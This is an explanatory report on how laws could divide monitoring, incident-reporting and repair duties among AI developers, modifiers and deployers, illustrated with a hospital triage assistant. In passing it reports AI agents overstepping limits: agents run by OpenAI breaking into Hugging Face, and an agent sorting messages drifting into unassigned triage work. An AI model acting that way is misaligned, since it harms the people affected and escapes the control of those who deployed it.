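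Lawmakers could instead add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Guidance lets a government try out requirements before making them binding, though thousands of small firms might not follow it. Tort law can deal with risks that nobody listed in advance, but it develops slowly, and an injured patient may struggle to prove which firm was careless. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

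Williams and colleagues recommend that governments at least issue guidance for both developers and modifiers. They say any regulation of developers should require them to work out which modifications would raise risk to an unacceptable level and to add safeguards where feasible. Williams and colleagues expect these rules for developers to be necessary. They are less sure about rules for modifiers, and want governments to investigate first whether modified models are causing harm.

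### When a modifier should share the duties

If harm continues despite the guidance and the rules for developers, Williams and colleagues suggest three questions to decide which modifiers a regulator should cover:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly alter the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
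3. If it did not, does it have other reasons to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, it has duties as well.

Regulators could list signs that should put a modifier on notice under the third question. In a preprint, Williams and colleagues suggest an explicit warning from the developer, a large gain in capability on tasks used in high-risk domains, or the use of a great deal of computation. They suggest setting the computation threshold at first to 10% of the amount that brings an original model under regulation. If the law covers models trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for modifiers would be 10²⁴, which is at most about a third of the EU's threshold for modifiers of such models. Training on the software firm's million emergency cases would still use thousands of times less computation than that. Williams and colleagues also suggest exempting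 modifiers if the developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

A modifier that the test covers would have to register with the authority and describe the original model, the changes and its plans for the modified version. It would also have to show that the changes keep the risk acceptable, or that it has taken effective measures against the added risk, such as confining the model to a restricted environment. To show that the risk is still acceptable, it could rely on the developer's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) if the changes do not materially affect that argument.

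Drug regulators already require something similar. The maker of a generic drug must show that its product is equivalent to the original. In the EU and UK, companies need only notify the regulator of minor changes to a licensed drug, but they need approval before making a change that could affect its safety, quality or effectiveness.

It is unclear how the test would apply to the triage assistant. If the law covers the base model, the software firm's duties depend on the third question, because the firm did not knowingly alter any safeguards. It fine-tuned the model to make it better at emergency medicine, where mistakes can kill. But Williams and colleagues leave regulators to decide when a risk is unacceptable, and a regulator concerned mainly with weapons and cyberattacks might exempt the firm.

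A bigger problem is that the test depends on what the modifier knows. The second question does not cover a firm that weakens a model's safeguards by accident. The third may not cover it either if the firm never tests the modified model, because it may then have no reason to suspect a problem. Lawmakers could require a basic safety test after any fine-tuning of a regulated model, but this would burden many of the small firms that Williams and colleagues want to spare.

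### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would also focus on developers, but they would regulate the company as a whole. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They do not choose among the possible duties, which range from publishing safety information to accepting close government supervision.

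One objection to laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation is that computation is becoming a poor measure of what a model can do. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047, the bill on advanced models that California's governor vetoed that year. Caputo (2025) explains that computation had seemed an attractive measure because regulators could track the resources that large training runs require and concentrate on the big companies best able to bear the burden. That becomes harder if progress no longer depends on ever larger initial training runs.

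A law about models would also miss dangers elsewhere in the company. A foreign government might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast this with medicines, which a manufacturer usually can't make riskier after shipping them. This contrast holds for hosted models, but a model with open weights is more like a shipped medicine.

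Regulating the company could also help with model updates. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer might have to disclose at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any of its models. Nobody would then have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules on particular uses can burden far more firms than rules on developers. In 2025, Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that covered AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans and health care. They argue that under the bill, an employer might have needed a risk plan and an impact assessment just to draft a job advertisement with a language model.

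LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments by a legal research institute, favours computation thresholds over company size for now, ideally combined with other measures, because they are clear, verifiable and correlated with risk. Some proposals combine the two, such as Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which uses computation, cost, performance, revenue and research spending, and exempts start-ups.

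The July 2026 text of Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, places its main duties on developers that meet both a compute threshold and a financial one. They must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, have taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill counts affiliated companies together, which would make it harder to avoid the rules through a subsidiary. But a lab with billions in funding and no revenue would escape those duties, a gap that the forum post *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* illustrates with the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

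Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies. Their argument is about new and severe risks from the most advanced systems, so it is little help with a triage assistant that misjudges one patient.

### Unforeseen uses, restrictions and open weights

Critics object that developers cannot foresee everything others will do with a model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only after a firm gives an AI agent particular tools and uses it in a particular setting, so the developer can't fully assess the risks in advance. Developers may also know little about companies beyond their direct customers, a limit that Cobbe and others, cited by Cen and colleagues, call the "accountability horizon".

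Williams and colleagues partly meet this objection. They would have developers look for dangerous modifications rather than predict every use, and under their test a modifier has duties if it has reason to suspect a danger the developer missed. But the test does not cover firms that leave the model unchanged. If a hospital uses an unmodified model for a task the model does badly, neither the hospital nor its software supplier has a duty under the test.

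Another objection is that developers will protect themselves by forbidding useful changes to their models. If a developer must answer for what customers do with fine-tuning, it may stop offering fine-tuning, or offer it only to a few large customers. Hospitals might then be left with a general model that handles emergency notes poorly. The FRONTIER Act could add to this pressure, since it lists a new fine-tuning option as an example of a "substantial modification" that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers might also store more of their customers' data to prove they are watching for misuse, which would be a serious problem for medical records.

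Williams and colleagues raise this objection themselves but give no data on how often developers would react this way, and they say the economic effects need further research. Some restrictions already exist, including limits on fine-tuning and terms that forbid customers from bypassing safety features.

The test might slightly reduce the pressure on developers to forbid modifications, because a regulator could act against a reckless modifier directly. But some pressure would remain, because developers would still be accountable for modifications. The test might also encourage excessive warnings. An explicit warning from the developer is one of the signs that can bring a modifier under the rules, so a cautious developer could warn against almost every change and lose little by doing so. Modifiers would then have to register and prove their safety even where the danger was slight.

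Open-weight models are the hardest case for placing the main duties on developers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the developer duties they propose would be impractical once anyone can download the model.

| Possible duty | If the developer hosts the model | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test how modifications could raise risk | It can test and add safeguards at any time | It can add safeguards only before release |
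| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | It can revise the margin later | It must get the margin right before release |
| Vet modifiers | It can refuse access | Anyone can download the model |
| Monitor fine-tuning and stop misuse | It can revoke access, though covert fine-tuning may escape notice | It sees nothing and has no access to revoke |
| Forbid dangerous changes in the licence | It can cut off a firm that breaks the terms | It must find the firm and take legal action |
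| Share information about limitations | It can write to its customers | It can publish a notice that users may never read |

The test helps with open weights because it gives the regulator authority over the modifier, which is often the only firm that can still change the model. However, the regulator must know that the modifier exists, and a criminal who removed a model's safeguards would not register, although an honest software firm probably would.

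SB 1047 would have gone further and required developers to be able to shut down their models, including modified versions. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains such a duty, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. No developer could carry out this duty for a model with open weights. The FRONTIER Act would apply earlier, since it lists the release of weights as another change that requires a risk assessment.

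## The case for placing the main duties on those who adapt and use models

If a model makes a mistake in a letter it drafts for a law firm, a lawyer will probably catch it before the letter goes out. If a hospital uses the same model to rank emergency patients, a mistake could kill someone. Supporters of the use-based view conclude that the law should focus on how a model is used. The hospital chose the task, knows its patients and decides whether a nurse checks each ranking, while the developer may not know that the hospital is using its model.

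While the EU was still drafting its AI Act, Engler (2022) argued in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that the main duties should fall on those who adapt and use models. A developer can improve its model in general, but it can't guarantee that the model will work well and without bias in tasks as different as searching legal documents and grading essays. Good design can't settle whether anyone should build a particular product. Rules on models would also cover trivial uses, such as adapting an image generator to recommend clothes.

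BSA, a trade association for business-software companies, makes a similar case in its June 2026 primer, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. It considers the deployer generally best placed to judge whether a use matches the tool's purpose, arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints, tasks that make up most of monitoring.

Many of these firms also answer to regulators that know their field. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and not create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. The triage case offers some support for this, since medical-device law already requires the patient's injury to be reported.

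### Judging a model that has no single purpose

A court or regulator can much more easily judge whether a triage assistant is safe enough for triage than whether a general model is safe enough across its many uses. A general model that refuses to discuss drug doses might protect a teenager but obstruct a nurse, so its developer could face complaints whether the model refuses or answers.

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares models to hammers and to the protocols that carry web pages and email. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and has no special rules on making hammers. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, uses the example of a car, whose manufacturer must make it fit for driving but does not have to prevent a suicide bomber from using it.

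These comparisons fit open-weight models better than hosted models, which the developer can still change. Howell's example also involves deliberate misuse, which is relevant to the bill she criticizes, California's SB 1047. The triage patient, however, was harmed by ordinary use of the product, and carmakers are responsible for brakes that fail in ordinary driving.

### Slower releases and fewer open models

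Howell argues that a developer required to anticipate risks, monitor use and shut a model down could never give up control of it, and so couldn't release it for others to adapt. She compares this to making artists liable for every offensive work that others derive from their art, which would lead artists to publish much less.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, argues in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that broad liability could leave the market to a few incumbents, because start-ups, unlike large companies, can't survive a long series of lawsuits. Developers might also restrict features or refuse whole categories of questions.

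The evidence for these effects is thin. The January 2026 a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* claims that uncertainty about regulation is already discouraging American open-source releases and pushing builders towards Chinese models. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* says that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. But they may choose the Chinese tools because these are cheaper or better, so the figure doesn't show that legal risk is holding American model developers back.

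### What developers would still owe

In the moderate version of the use-based view, developers owe their customers information, and downstream firms have nearly all the other duties. In the strong version, developers owe almost nothing after releasing a model unless they are plainly at fault.

Engler's article is an early statement of the moderate version. Under its proposal, a developer that wanted to sell its model for a high-risk use, such as hiring or medicine, would have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The downstream firm could then devise its own tests, use other AI models to search for weaknesses, or remove parts of the model. Engler argued that downstream firms with this access and documentation "can fully bear responsibility" for the results.

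Engler thought access through a developer's interface might be the worst arrangement for safety. It limits how a customer can examine or change the model, and developers charge by the amount of data, which discourages extensive testing. The triage firm has this kind of access, so it would not meet Engler's condition for taking full responsibility. A firm that downloads open weights has the model but may lack the documentation, since the AI Act exempts most open-source developers from supplying it.

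Engler conceded that his plan would do nothing about deepfakes, harassment and other misuse outside commercial products. It would probably make such misuse slightly worse, because more copies of the models would circulate. He would leave these harms to other measures, such as content moderation by online platforms.

BSA also wants duties to follow roles. Its primer says a developer could describe issues in its model's design and training, but does not ask developers to hand over their models. On fine-tuning, BSA (2025) argued that anyone who modifies a model should take on a developer's duties only above a high threshold, based on risk rather than computing power or money spent. It also argued that a company that builds a modified model into its own application, without selling the model separately, should not count as the model's provider but should still share relevant information about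 its changes.

Under that rule, the triage firm would avoid a developer's duties no matter how much its fine-tuning had changed the model. BSA has an interest here because its members sell software to the hospitals and employers that would do much of the monitoring.

a16z comes close to the strong version. Its guide proposes a rebuttable presumption that users are liable for the outputs they prompt. A court would start from the assumption that the user is responsible, and the injured person could overcome it by showing that responsibility clearly lay with the developer, for instance because it had designed the product for wrongdoing. Many developers already disclaim responsibility for users' conduct in their licences.

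a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would also have developers of the more powerful base models publish a short list of facts:

- who built the model;
- when they released it, and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports;
- its languages;
- its terms of service or licence.

The triage firm would not learn from any of this how the model performed in tests or what mistakes it tends to make. The list is shorter than the minimum the AI Act already requires.

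a16z's proposals also differ from BSA's in what they ask of downstream firms. BSA would give deployers responsibilities while they use a product. a16z mainly wants to punish harmful use afterwards, and it criticises audits and impact assessments as weak substitutes for enforcing the law. A hospital might monitor its triage assistant for fear of a lawsuit, but no rule in a16z's plan would require it to.

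### The US administration's changing position

The White House framework of March 2026 recommends that states not be allowed to regulate AI development or to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It also advises against creating a new federal rulemaker. Together, these recommendations would leave developers with few duties specific to AI, much as in the strong version.

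The clause on third parties is narrower than it may sound. It would restrict the states but does not mention federal law. States could still enforce general laws, including consumer protection laws, against developers. The framework leaves unclear whether "penalize" covers only fines or also compensation for victims. The clause also applies only to unlawful conduct, such as fraud committed with a chatbot. A hospital that followed a bad ranking in good faith may have broken no law, and the clause would then not protect the developer.

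Lawyers have compared the proposal to Section 230, the American law that prevents courts from treating websites as the publishers of what their users post. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* points out that the new clause would instead limit penalties under state law. The clause could be hard to apply, because the same harm may result from both a user's crime and a weakness in the model's design. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) calls this a grey area.

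Not all Republicans agreed with the White House. Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that treated developers' liability differently, according to the National Law Review.

The administration sounded different by September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as reported in FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). At the same hearing he called for more American open-source models, although a16z and Howell argue that liability for downstream harm would discourage such models.

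A week later, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026), Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. That does not contradict the March clause, because OpenAI, not a third party, was running the agents. But Bessent's general statement to Congress made no exception for harm caused by customers.

On 9 October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing the reporting process. Developers would have reporting and remediation duties after release, which the strong version rejects. So far, these duties rest on a statement, not a statute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability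 push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the administration still prefers lawsuits to new rules, and that American law leaves unclear whether a model's builder or its business user is to blame. The March framework remains a good source for the use-based view, but it is no longer a reliable guide to the administration's policy.

### Small firms and limited expertise

Perault and a16z want to spare start-ups the cost of complying with rules on developers. But many downstream firms are small too, and a clinic with a dozen staff is less able to evaluate a language model than a start-up that builds one. Moving the duties downstream could shift the burden from a few dozen young AI companies to thousands of clinics, shops and software firms.

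One reply, suggested by BSA's principle, is that a deployer needs to understand its own work more than it needs to understand the model. An experienced nurse doesn't need to know how the developer trained the assistant to see that it has ranked a very sick patient too low. This is a good answer for monitoring. It's weaker for remediation, since the clinic can stop using the product but probably can't repair it.

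a16z's answer is that punishing harm after the event costs careful firms less than paperwork beforehand. Its roadmap would have judges in negligence cases consider whether a firm took good-faith precautions that were reasonable for its size and industry. This would protect a small clinic from unfair blame, but the patients would still be relying on whatever precautions a small clinic could afford.

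The plan also depends on capable enforcers. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training, and a16z warns in its guide that liability rules become "paper tigers" if agencies lack staff and money.

### Faults that downstream firms inherit

BSA acknowledges that deployers and the firms that build models into products usually lack direct insight into how a developer trained a model. It expects developers to fill this gap by describing what they know.

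But a developer can't describe a fault that it hasn't found. Suppose the base model misreads a phrase that appears in one of every 20,000 nurses' notes. If the triage firm tests its assistant on 5,000 randomly chosen notes, there is only about a 22% chance that any of them contain the phrase. Engler's plan would give the firm better tools to look for such faults, but the firm would need specialists and powerful computers to use them.

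a16z gives a different answer to the argument that the law should put liability on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply. Its guide accepts that developers can change a model's design and users can't. But it argues that the changes would often be too broad. To stop a few users from extracting illegal material through repeated manipulation, a developer might make its answers so generic that everyone else got a worse product.

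This argument is reasonable for misuse, where the feature that helps a criminal may also help honest users. It is much weaker for the misread phrase, because correcting that error would make the model more useful to nearly everyone, and only the developer can correct it in the base model. In some economic models, regulating only downstream firms can lower safety.

### One fault, seen one case at a time

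The misread phrase would be just as hard to notice in use. A hospital that treats 40,000 emergency patients a year, with one note each, would see it about twice a year, and the staff might blame both cases on a busy night. A hundred such hospitals would together have about 200 cases a year, but each could monitor its assistant conscientiously without ever seeing a pattern.

Supporters can reply that a sector regulator would see the problem, because all the hospitals would send their reports to the same office. This could work if the hospitals recognised the cases as worth reporting. But a health regulator would not normally hear from an insurer whose claims tool misread the same phrase, and may have no authority over the developer.

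a16z's guide offers another partial answer. It would give developers legal protection for reports of model failures that they promptly submit to a federal agency, similar to the protection that American law gives to reports of cyberattacks. Hoefer likewise argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. But a developer can contribute to that record only if it learns of the failures.

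The moderate version could address this difficulty if downstream firms also had to send information back to developers. Engler's article proposes only that developers pass information and models downstream. BSA's primer lists receiving complaints among the things deployers do well, but it does not propose requiring them to pass those complaints on.

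## The case for dividing duties by what each party controls

People who would divide safety duties by control want each party to answer for its own choices. They reason that a hospital can't correct a phrase that the base model misreads, and that a developer can't make a nurse double-check a ranking. The developer would answer for how it trained and tested the model and for its decision to release it. The application provider would answer for the data and tools it connected to the model, and for what it lets the product do without a person's approval. The deployer would answer for how its staff supervise the product and for the conditions in which they use it.

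*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) draws the principle from experience with Drupal, the open-source website software Buytaert founded. Anyone can copy Drupal and set up a fraudulent site, and the site's owner is responsible for the fraud. But if someone reports a security hole in Drupal's code, the project's security team prepares a fix in private, then publishes it and tells site owners to upgrade. The team has to fix the code because it controls the code, even though it can't make anyone install the fix.

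An AI model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the people who configured the product allowed it. Buytaert wants government rules to divide duties by what each party controls, as they do for cars. Manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for the harm that follows.

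Some writers add other tests to control. Reed and colleagues also weigh each party's contribution and knowledge, and Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also considers foreseeability, benefit and capability. These tests matter when a small firm formally controls a choice but cannot know what it will lead to.

### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

The economic argument for this position goes back to the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. On this view, when either of two parties could have prevented an accident alone, the law should hold liable the one who could have done so more cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998).

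Suppose the developer could correct the misread phrase for €200,000. Each of the hundred hospitals that use the triage assistant could instead pay €30,000 a year for a second nurse to check every ranking, or €3 million a year across all of them. The developer is the least-cost avoider, and hiring second nurses would waste money. But if one hospital's staff keep typing blood pressure into the wrong box, that hospital is the least-cost avoider, because it can solve the problem with an afternoon's training.

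The test can therefore assign a duty to either party. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), economic studies tend to find that developers are the least-cost avoiders, especially if they know much more about the model than the firms that operate it. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion for breaches of securities law. A stockbroker that uses a general model has a compliance department, and the model's developer probably knows little about the rules for stockbrokers. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different harms.

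The test gives no single answer if preventing the harm takes precautions by both parties. Say the developer spends x on precautions, the hospital spends y, and the expected harm is d(x, y). Society does best when x + y + d(x, y) is as small as possible. If either party's precautions can fully replace the other's, the cheapest solution sets x or y to zero, and the only legal question is which party should take precautions. Otherwise both should spend something, and each should keep spending until another euro would prevent only a euro of expected harm, assuming the other party does its part.

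For example, the software firm could make the assistant flag uncertain rankings. Without the flags, a nurse can't tell which of a hundred patients to look at again, but the flags are useless if no nurse looks at them. Neither the firm nor the hospital can prevent the harm alone, so asking which could act more cheaply doesn't help.

A court could split the loss between developer and deployer by a fixed percentage, but Schäfer and Schönenberger show that both would take too little care. A firm that bears half of a €100,000 loss saves only €50,000 by preventing it, so it won't spend €60,000 to do so, even though society would gain. This is a reason to give each party its own duties instead of a fixed share of the loss.

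*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives another reason to set those tasks before anything goes wrong. In its model, either party could prevent the accident, but neither knows the other's costs, so neither can predict whom a court would blame. Each party's precautions also protect the other from liability, so both are tempted to leave the work to the other, and both spend too little. Fines for breaking a rule of conduct avoid this problem because a party pays for its own breach whether or not an accident follows. The result assumes an ideal regulator and parties that can't agree in advance who will take precautions. A developer can make such an agreement with its direct customer but often has no contract with a hospital.

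### Nine duties for the triage assistant

If the developer hosts the model and keeps ordinary logs, dividing the three duties by control would give roughly this result:

| Duty | Developer | Medical software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Test every version of the base model; look for the same error across customers | Compare rankings with patients' outcomes; retest the assistant whenever the base model changes | Have staff check rankings against the patient in front of them; record outcomes and overruled rankings |
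| Incident reporting | Warn all customers about faults in the base model; report serious incidents to the AI regulator | Tell the medical regulator and every other hospital; tell the developer if the base model may be at fault | Tell the software firm and the regulator that a patient came to harm |
| Remediation | Correct the base model or restore an earlier version | Retrain the assistant, change its instructions, return to an earlier version or switch it off | Stop using the assistant or add a second check |

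With these duties in place, a report of the misread phrase could reach the developer, the one company able to correct the error. The hospital would report the patient's case. The software firm would reproduce the error, trace it to the base model and tell the developer, which would correct it and warn its other customers, including the insurer and the pharmacy. EU law doesn't require the software firm to tell the developer, and it doesn't clearly require the developer to repair the model.

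Some of these duties depend on how the software firm accesses the model. With zero data retention, the developer couldn't search old requests for the same error, and with open weights, the software firm would have to correct its own copy.

Nine duties also cost more to supervise than one. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, lists administrative costs among those that Calabresi's least-cost avoider test was meant to reduce. If a regulator had to check all three firms after every incident, the added cost might offset some of the benefit of dividing the duties.

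### How the Partnership on AI divides the work

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, has drawn up a similar division for models with open weights, based on a workshop it held with the software platform GitHub in April 2024. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists 15 measures and names the main actors and any supporting actors for each. Four of the measures directly concern monitoring, reporting and remediation.

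| Measure | Main actors | Supporting actors |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misuse, unintended uses and user feedback | Developers, application providers | Modifiers, hosts |
| Set up channels for reporting incidents | Developers, hosts, application providers | Modifiers |
| Plan for incidents and for withdrawing a model | Developers, hosts | Modifiers |
| Build safety measures for a particular use | Modifiers, application providers | None |

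Including hosts is useful because even a host that only offers downloads can act on reports of abuse and make a dangerous model harder to find.

However, the guidance leaves out deployers. Hospitals and employers would count as users, and it gives users no measures to carry out. The reporting channels therefore depend on people knowing about them and choosing to use them. In the triage case, the only organisation that knows what happened to the patient would have no responsibility to tell anyone.

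Modifiers have only a supporting role in the first three measures, although their changes can weaken a model's safeguards. This limited role makes little difference to the triage firm, which also sells the product and so has the larger role of an application provider. It matters more for a firm that fine-tunes a model and publishes the result for others to build on. The guidance still asks modifiers and application providers to detect and deal with problems in their own uses of a model.

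For the most advanced hosted models, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* gives the developer much the same duties as the triage table. The developer should monitor performance and unintended uses, including risks that arise when someone combines its model with others. It should notify regulators and partners of critical incidents, and decide in advance when to limit the model to fewer uses, suspend it for repair or retire it. It should also give application providers a clear way to send feedback.

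All of this is voluntary. The Partnership on AI also acknowledges that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" in a complex chain. It names actors for all 15 measures but still lists as an open question which actors are best suited to which measures.

### Four linked systems and one update

A paper that Daniel Schnurr wrote for CERRE describes a case in which the cracks are easy to see. A hospital buys four AI systems from different vendors and links them through its clinical information system:

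- System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation.
- System B suggests anaesthetic doses and is more cautious if A has rated the patient high-risk.
- System C watches patients after the operation and raises an alarm if their vital signs worsen. It reacts to smaller changes in patients whom A rated high-risk, and to larger ones in low-risk patients, so that staff don't face constant false alarms.
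- System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

A's vendor then retrains its system on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But A's scores now mean something slightly different, and B and C may be receiving scores outside the range their vendors tested, so C can get worse even though nobody has changed it.

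Suppose the old version of A rated nearly everyone over 75 as high-risk. C's vendor would have tested its less sensitive setting almost entirely on younger patients. When the new version correctly rates a fit 78-year-old as low-risk, C applies the less sensitive setting, and the alarm comes an hour late. A's vendor can show that its scores have improved, and C's vendor that its software hasn't changed.

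Each party controlled part of what went wrong. A's vendor chose the update but may not know that C uses A's scores. C's vendor chose the alarm settings, but nobody told it about the update. The hospital chose to link the systems, so it should be responsible for the link, but few hospitals could retest all four products whenever one changes. CERRE's paper concludes that it is not obvious how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the operator that connects their systems.

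More specific duties would help. A's vendor could announce any update that shifts its scores, and C's vendor could build in a warning for scores it has never tested. The hospital could keep a record of which system feeds which and delay an update until the affected vendors have replied. Each task is within one party's control, but somebody has to think of it before the update, and a table of duties written for a single product would probably leave it out.

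### Agents that choose their own tools and tasks

Control is easy to attribute when an agent misuses a tool that someone gave it. If an application provider lets an agent delete records without approval, the provider should be responsible for the deletion. Control is also easy to attribute when one company both trains and runs the agents, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

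Dividing duties this way is much harder when several firms are involved and the agent takes on a task that none of them assigned. CERRE's paper gives the example of a general assistant whose provider adds planning and outside tools. Once an organisation connects it to internal systems, the assistant may start doing work that the AI Act treats as high-risk, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. A hospital might ask such an agent to clear a backlog of patients' messages, for instance, and the agent might begin doing triage, sorting the messages by how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The Act's rule for firms that change a system's purpose fits badly here, because no firm has changed the purpose.

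An agent's behaviour can also depend on who is using it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. The business started poorly but did much better in Anthropic's own offices after the company improved the model and added a second agent as a supervisor. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Those models are now about a year old or more, but success in a developer's own offices may still be a poor guide to what an agent will do in a customer's.

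Researchers disagree about whether AI agents shift responsibility towards developers or deployers. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, studies find that operators can do less to reduce harm as a model becomes more autonomous, which favours placing more liability on developers. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, think agents shift much of the risk to deployment choices.

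These views may apply at different times. Before an agent starts work, the hospital can limit which records and tools it can reach. Once the agent is running, staff can't check every step and have to rely on how the developer trained it. Dividing duties by control would make the hospital responsible for keeping permissions narrow and the developer responsible for making the agent behave reliably within them. Even so, the agent that sorted messages needed only permissions the hospital had good reason to give, and its sorting might look helpful in any test the developer ran.

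### When control is shared or disputed

Critics can say that control is harder to establish after an incident, when each firm has a reason to describe its own part as small. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out how hard it is to prove each party's share if one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user then causes harm. Meyers and colleagues accept that it can be useful to name one main party before a product goes on sale. But they consider rigid roles counterproductive when unforeseen harms appear afterwards, and they would require everyone to share the information needed to resolve the incident.

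The nearest person can also be mistaken for the one in control. Segal argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (2026) that a doctor, driver or loan officer often looks like the least-cost avoider but has no real control over the risks built into the system. Segal would concentrate liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best able to observe and manage risk across all the people a system affects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly objects that the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. In the triage table, the nurse's check should count as control only if the nurse has the time and information to disagree with the assistant.

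Firms might also give up control to avoid the duties that come with it. A developer could stop keeping logs, or publish its model's weights and disclaim responsibility for what happens next. Buytaert answers that releasing the weights is itself a choice the developer controls. Because nobody can recall published weights, Buytaert would let a government block a release, but only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The law could similarly hold developers accountable for choosing not to keep logs.

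Supporters can deal with the remaining disputes by naming a default holder, who must act if no one else clearly has the duty. Reed and colleagues would hold the regulated user responsible first. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) instead suggests giving developers and deployers of continuously deployed AI a joint duty to correct unlawful outcomes quickly, which developers could not pass down the chain by contract. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* borrows from the American "superfund" law on cleaning up polluted sites. Every firm that contributed would be liable for its share unless it could show otherwise, and a firm that had removed a model's safeguards would be liable for more.

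These defaults would work differently for the hospital with four systems. If the hospital is responsible first, it can act the same night by using C's most sensitive setting for everyone and accepting the false alarms, but it would struggle to find the cause. A joint duty would cover the vendors that can find the cause, though each might wait for the others to act. The superfund rule would encourage every vendor to keep good records, but it mainly determines who pays, perhaps years later. The hospital could therefore be responsible by default for limiting the harm, and the vendors of the linked systems for finding and repairing the fault.

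A default barely weakens the principle as long as few incidents depend on it, but more will as hospitals link more systems and give agents broader tasks. A default holder that had to handle most incidents would be in nearly the same position as the marketing authorisation holder in drug law, which is responsible for the whole product from the start.

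## The case for one answerable party, as in drug safety

Every medicine on sale in the European Union has a marketing authorisation holder, the company that holds the licence to sell it. Other companies may press the tablets, ship them or answer the complaints line. But if a patient reports a side effect and nobody looks into it, the authorities know which company to ask. Supporters of this position likewise want one company for each AI product to be required to gather reports of harm and act on them, however many suppliers helped make it.

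### What the holder must do

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), which lawmakers have since expanded, requires the holder to have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance at all times. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's safety monitoring. The authorities have this person's name and contact details. The holder must also keep a master file that describes how the monitoring works, audit the system regularly, and keep the main audit findings in the file until it has corrected the problems.

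The holder must record every suspected adverse reaction it learns of, anywhere in the world, and can't reject a report just because it came from a patient. It has 15 days to enter a serious reaction in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of side effects, and 90 days to enter a non-serious one that occurred in the EU. Most holders must also report periodically on the medicine's benefits and risks, including sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken it.

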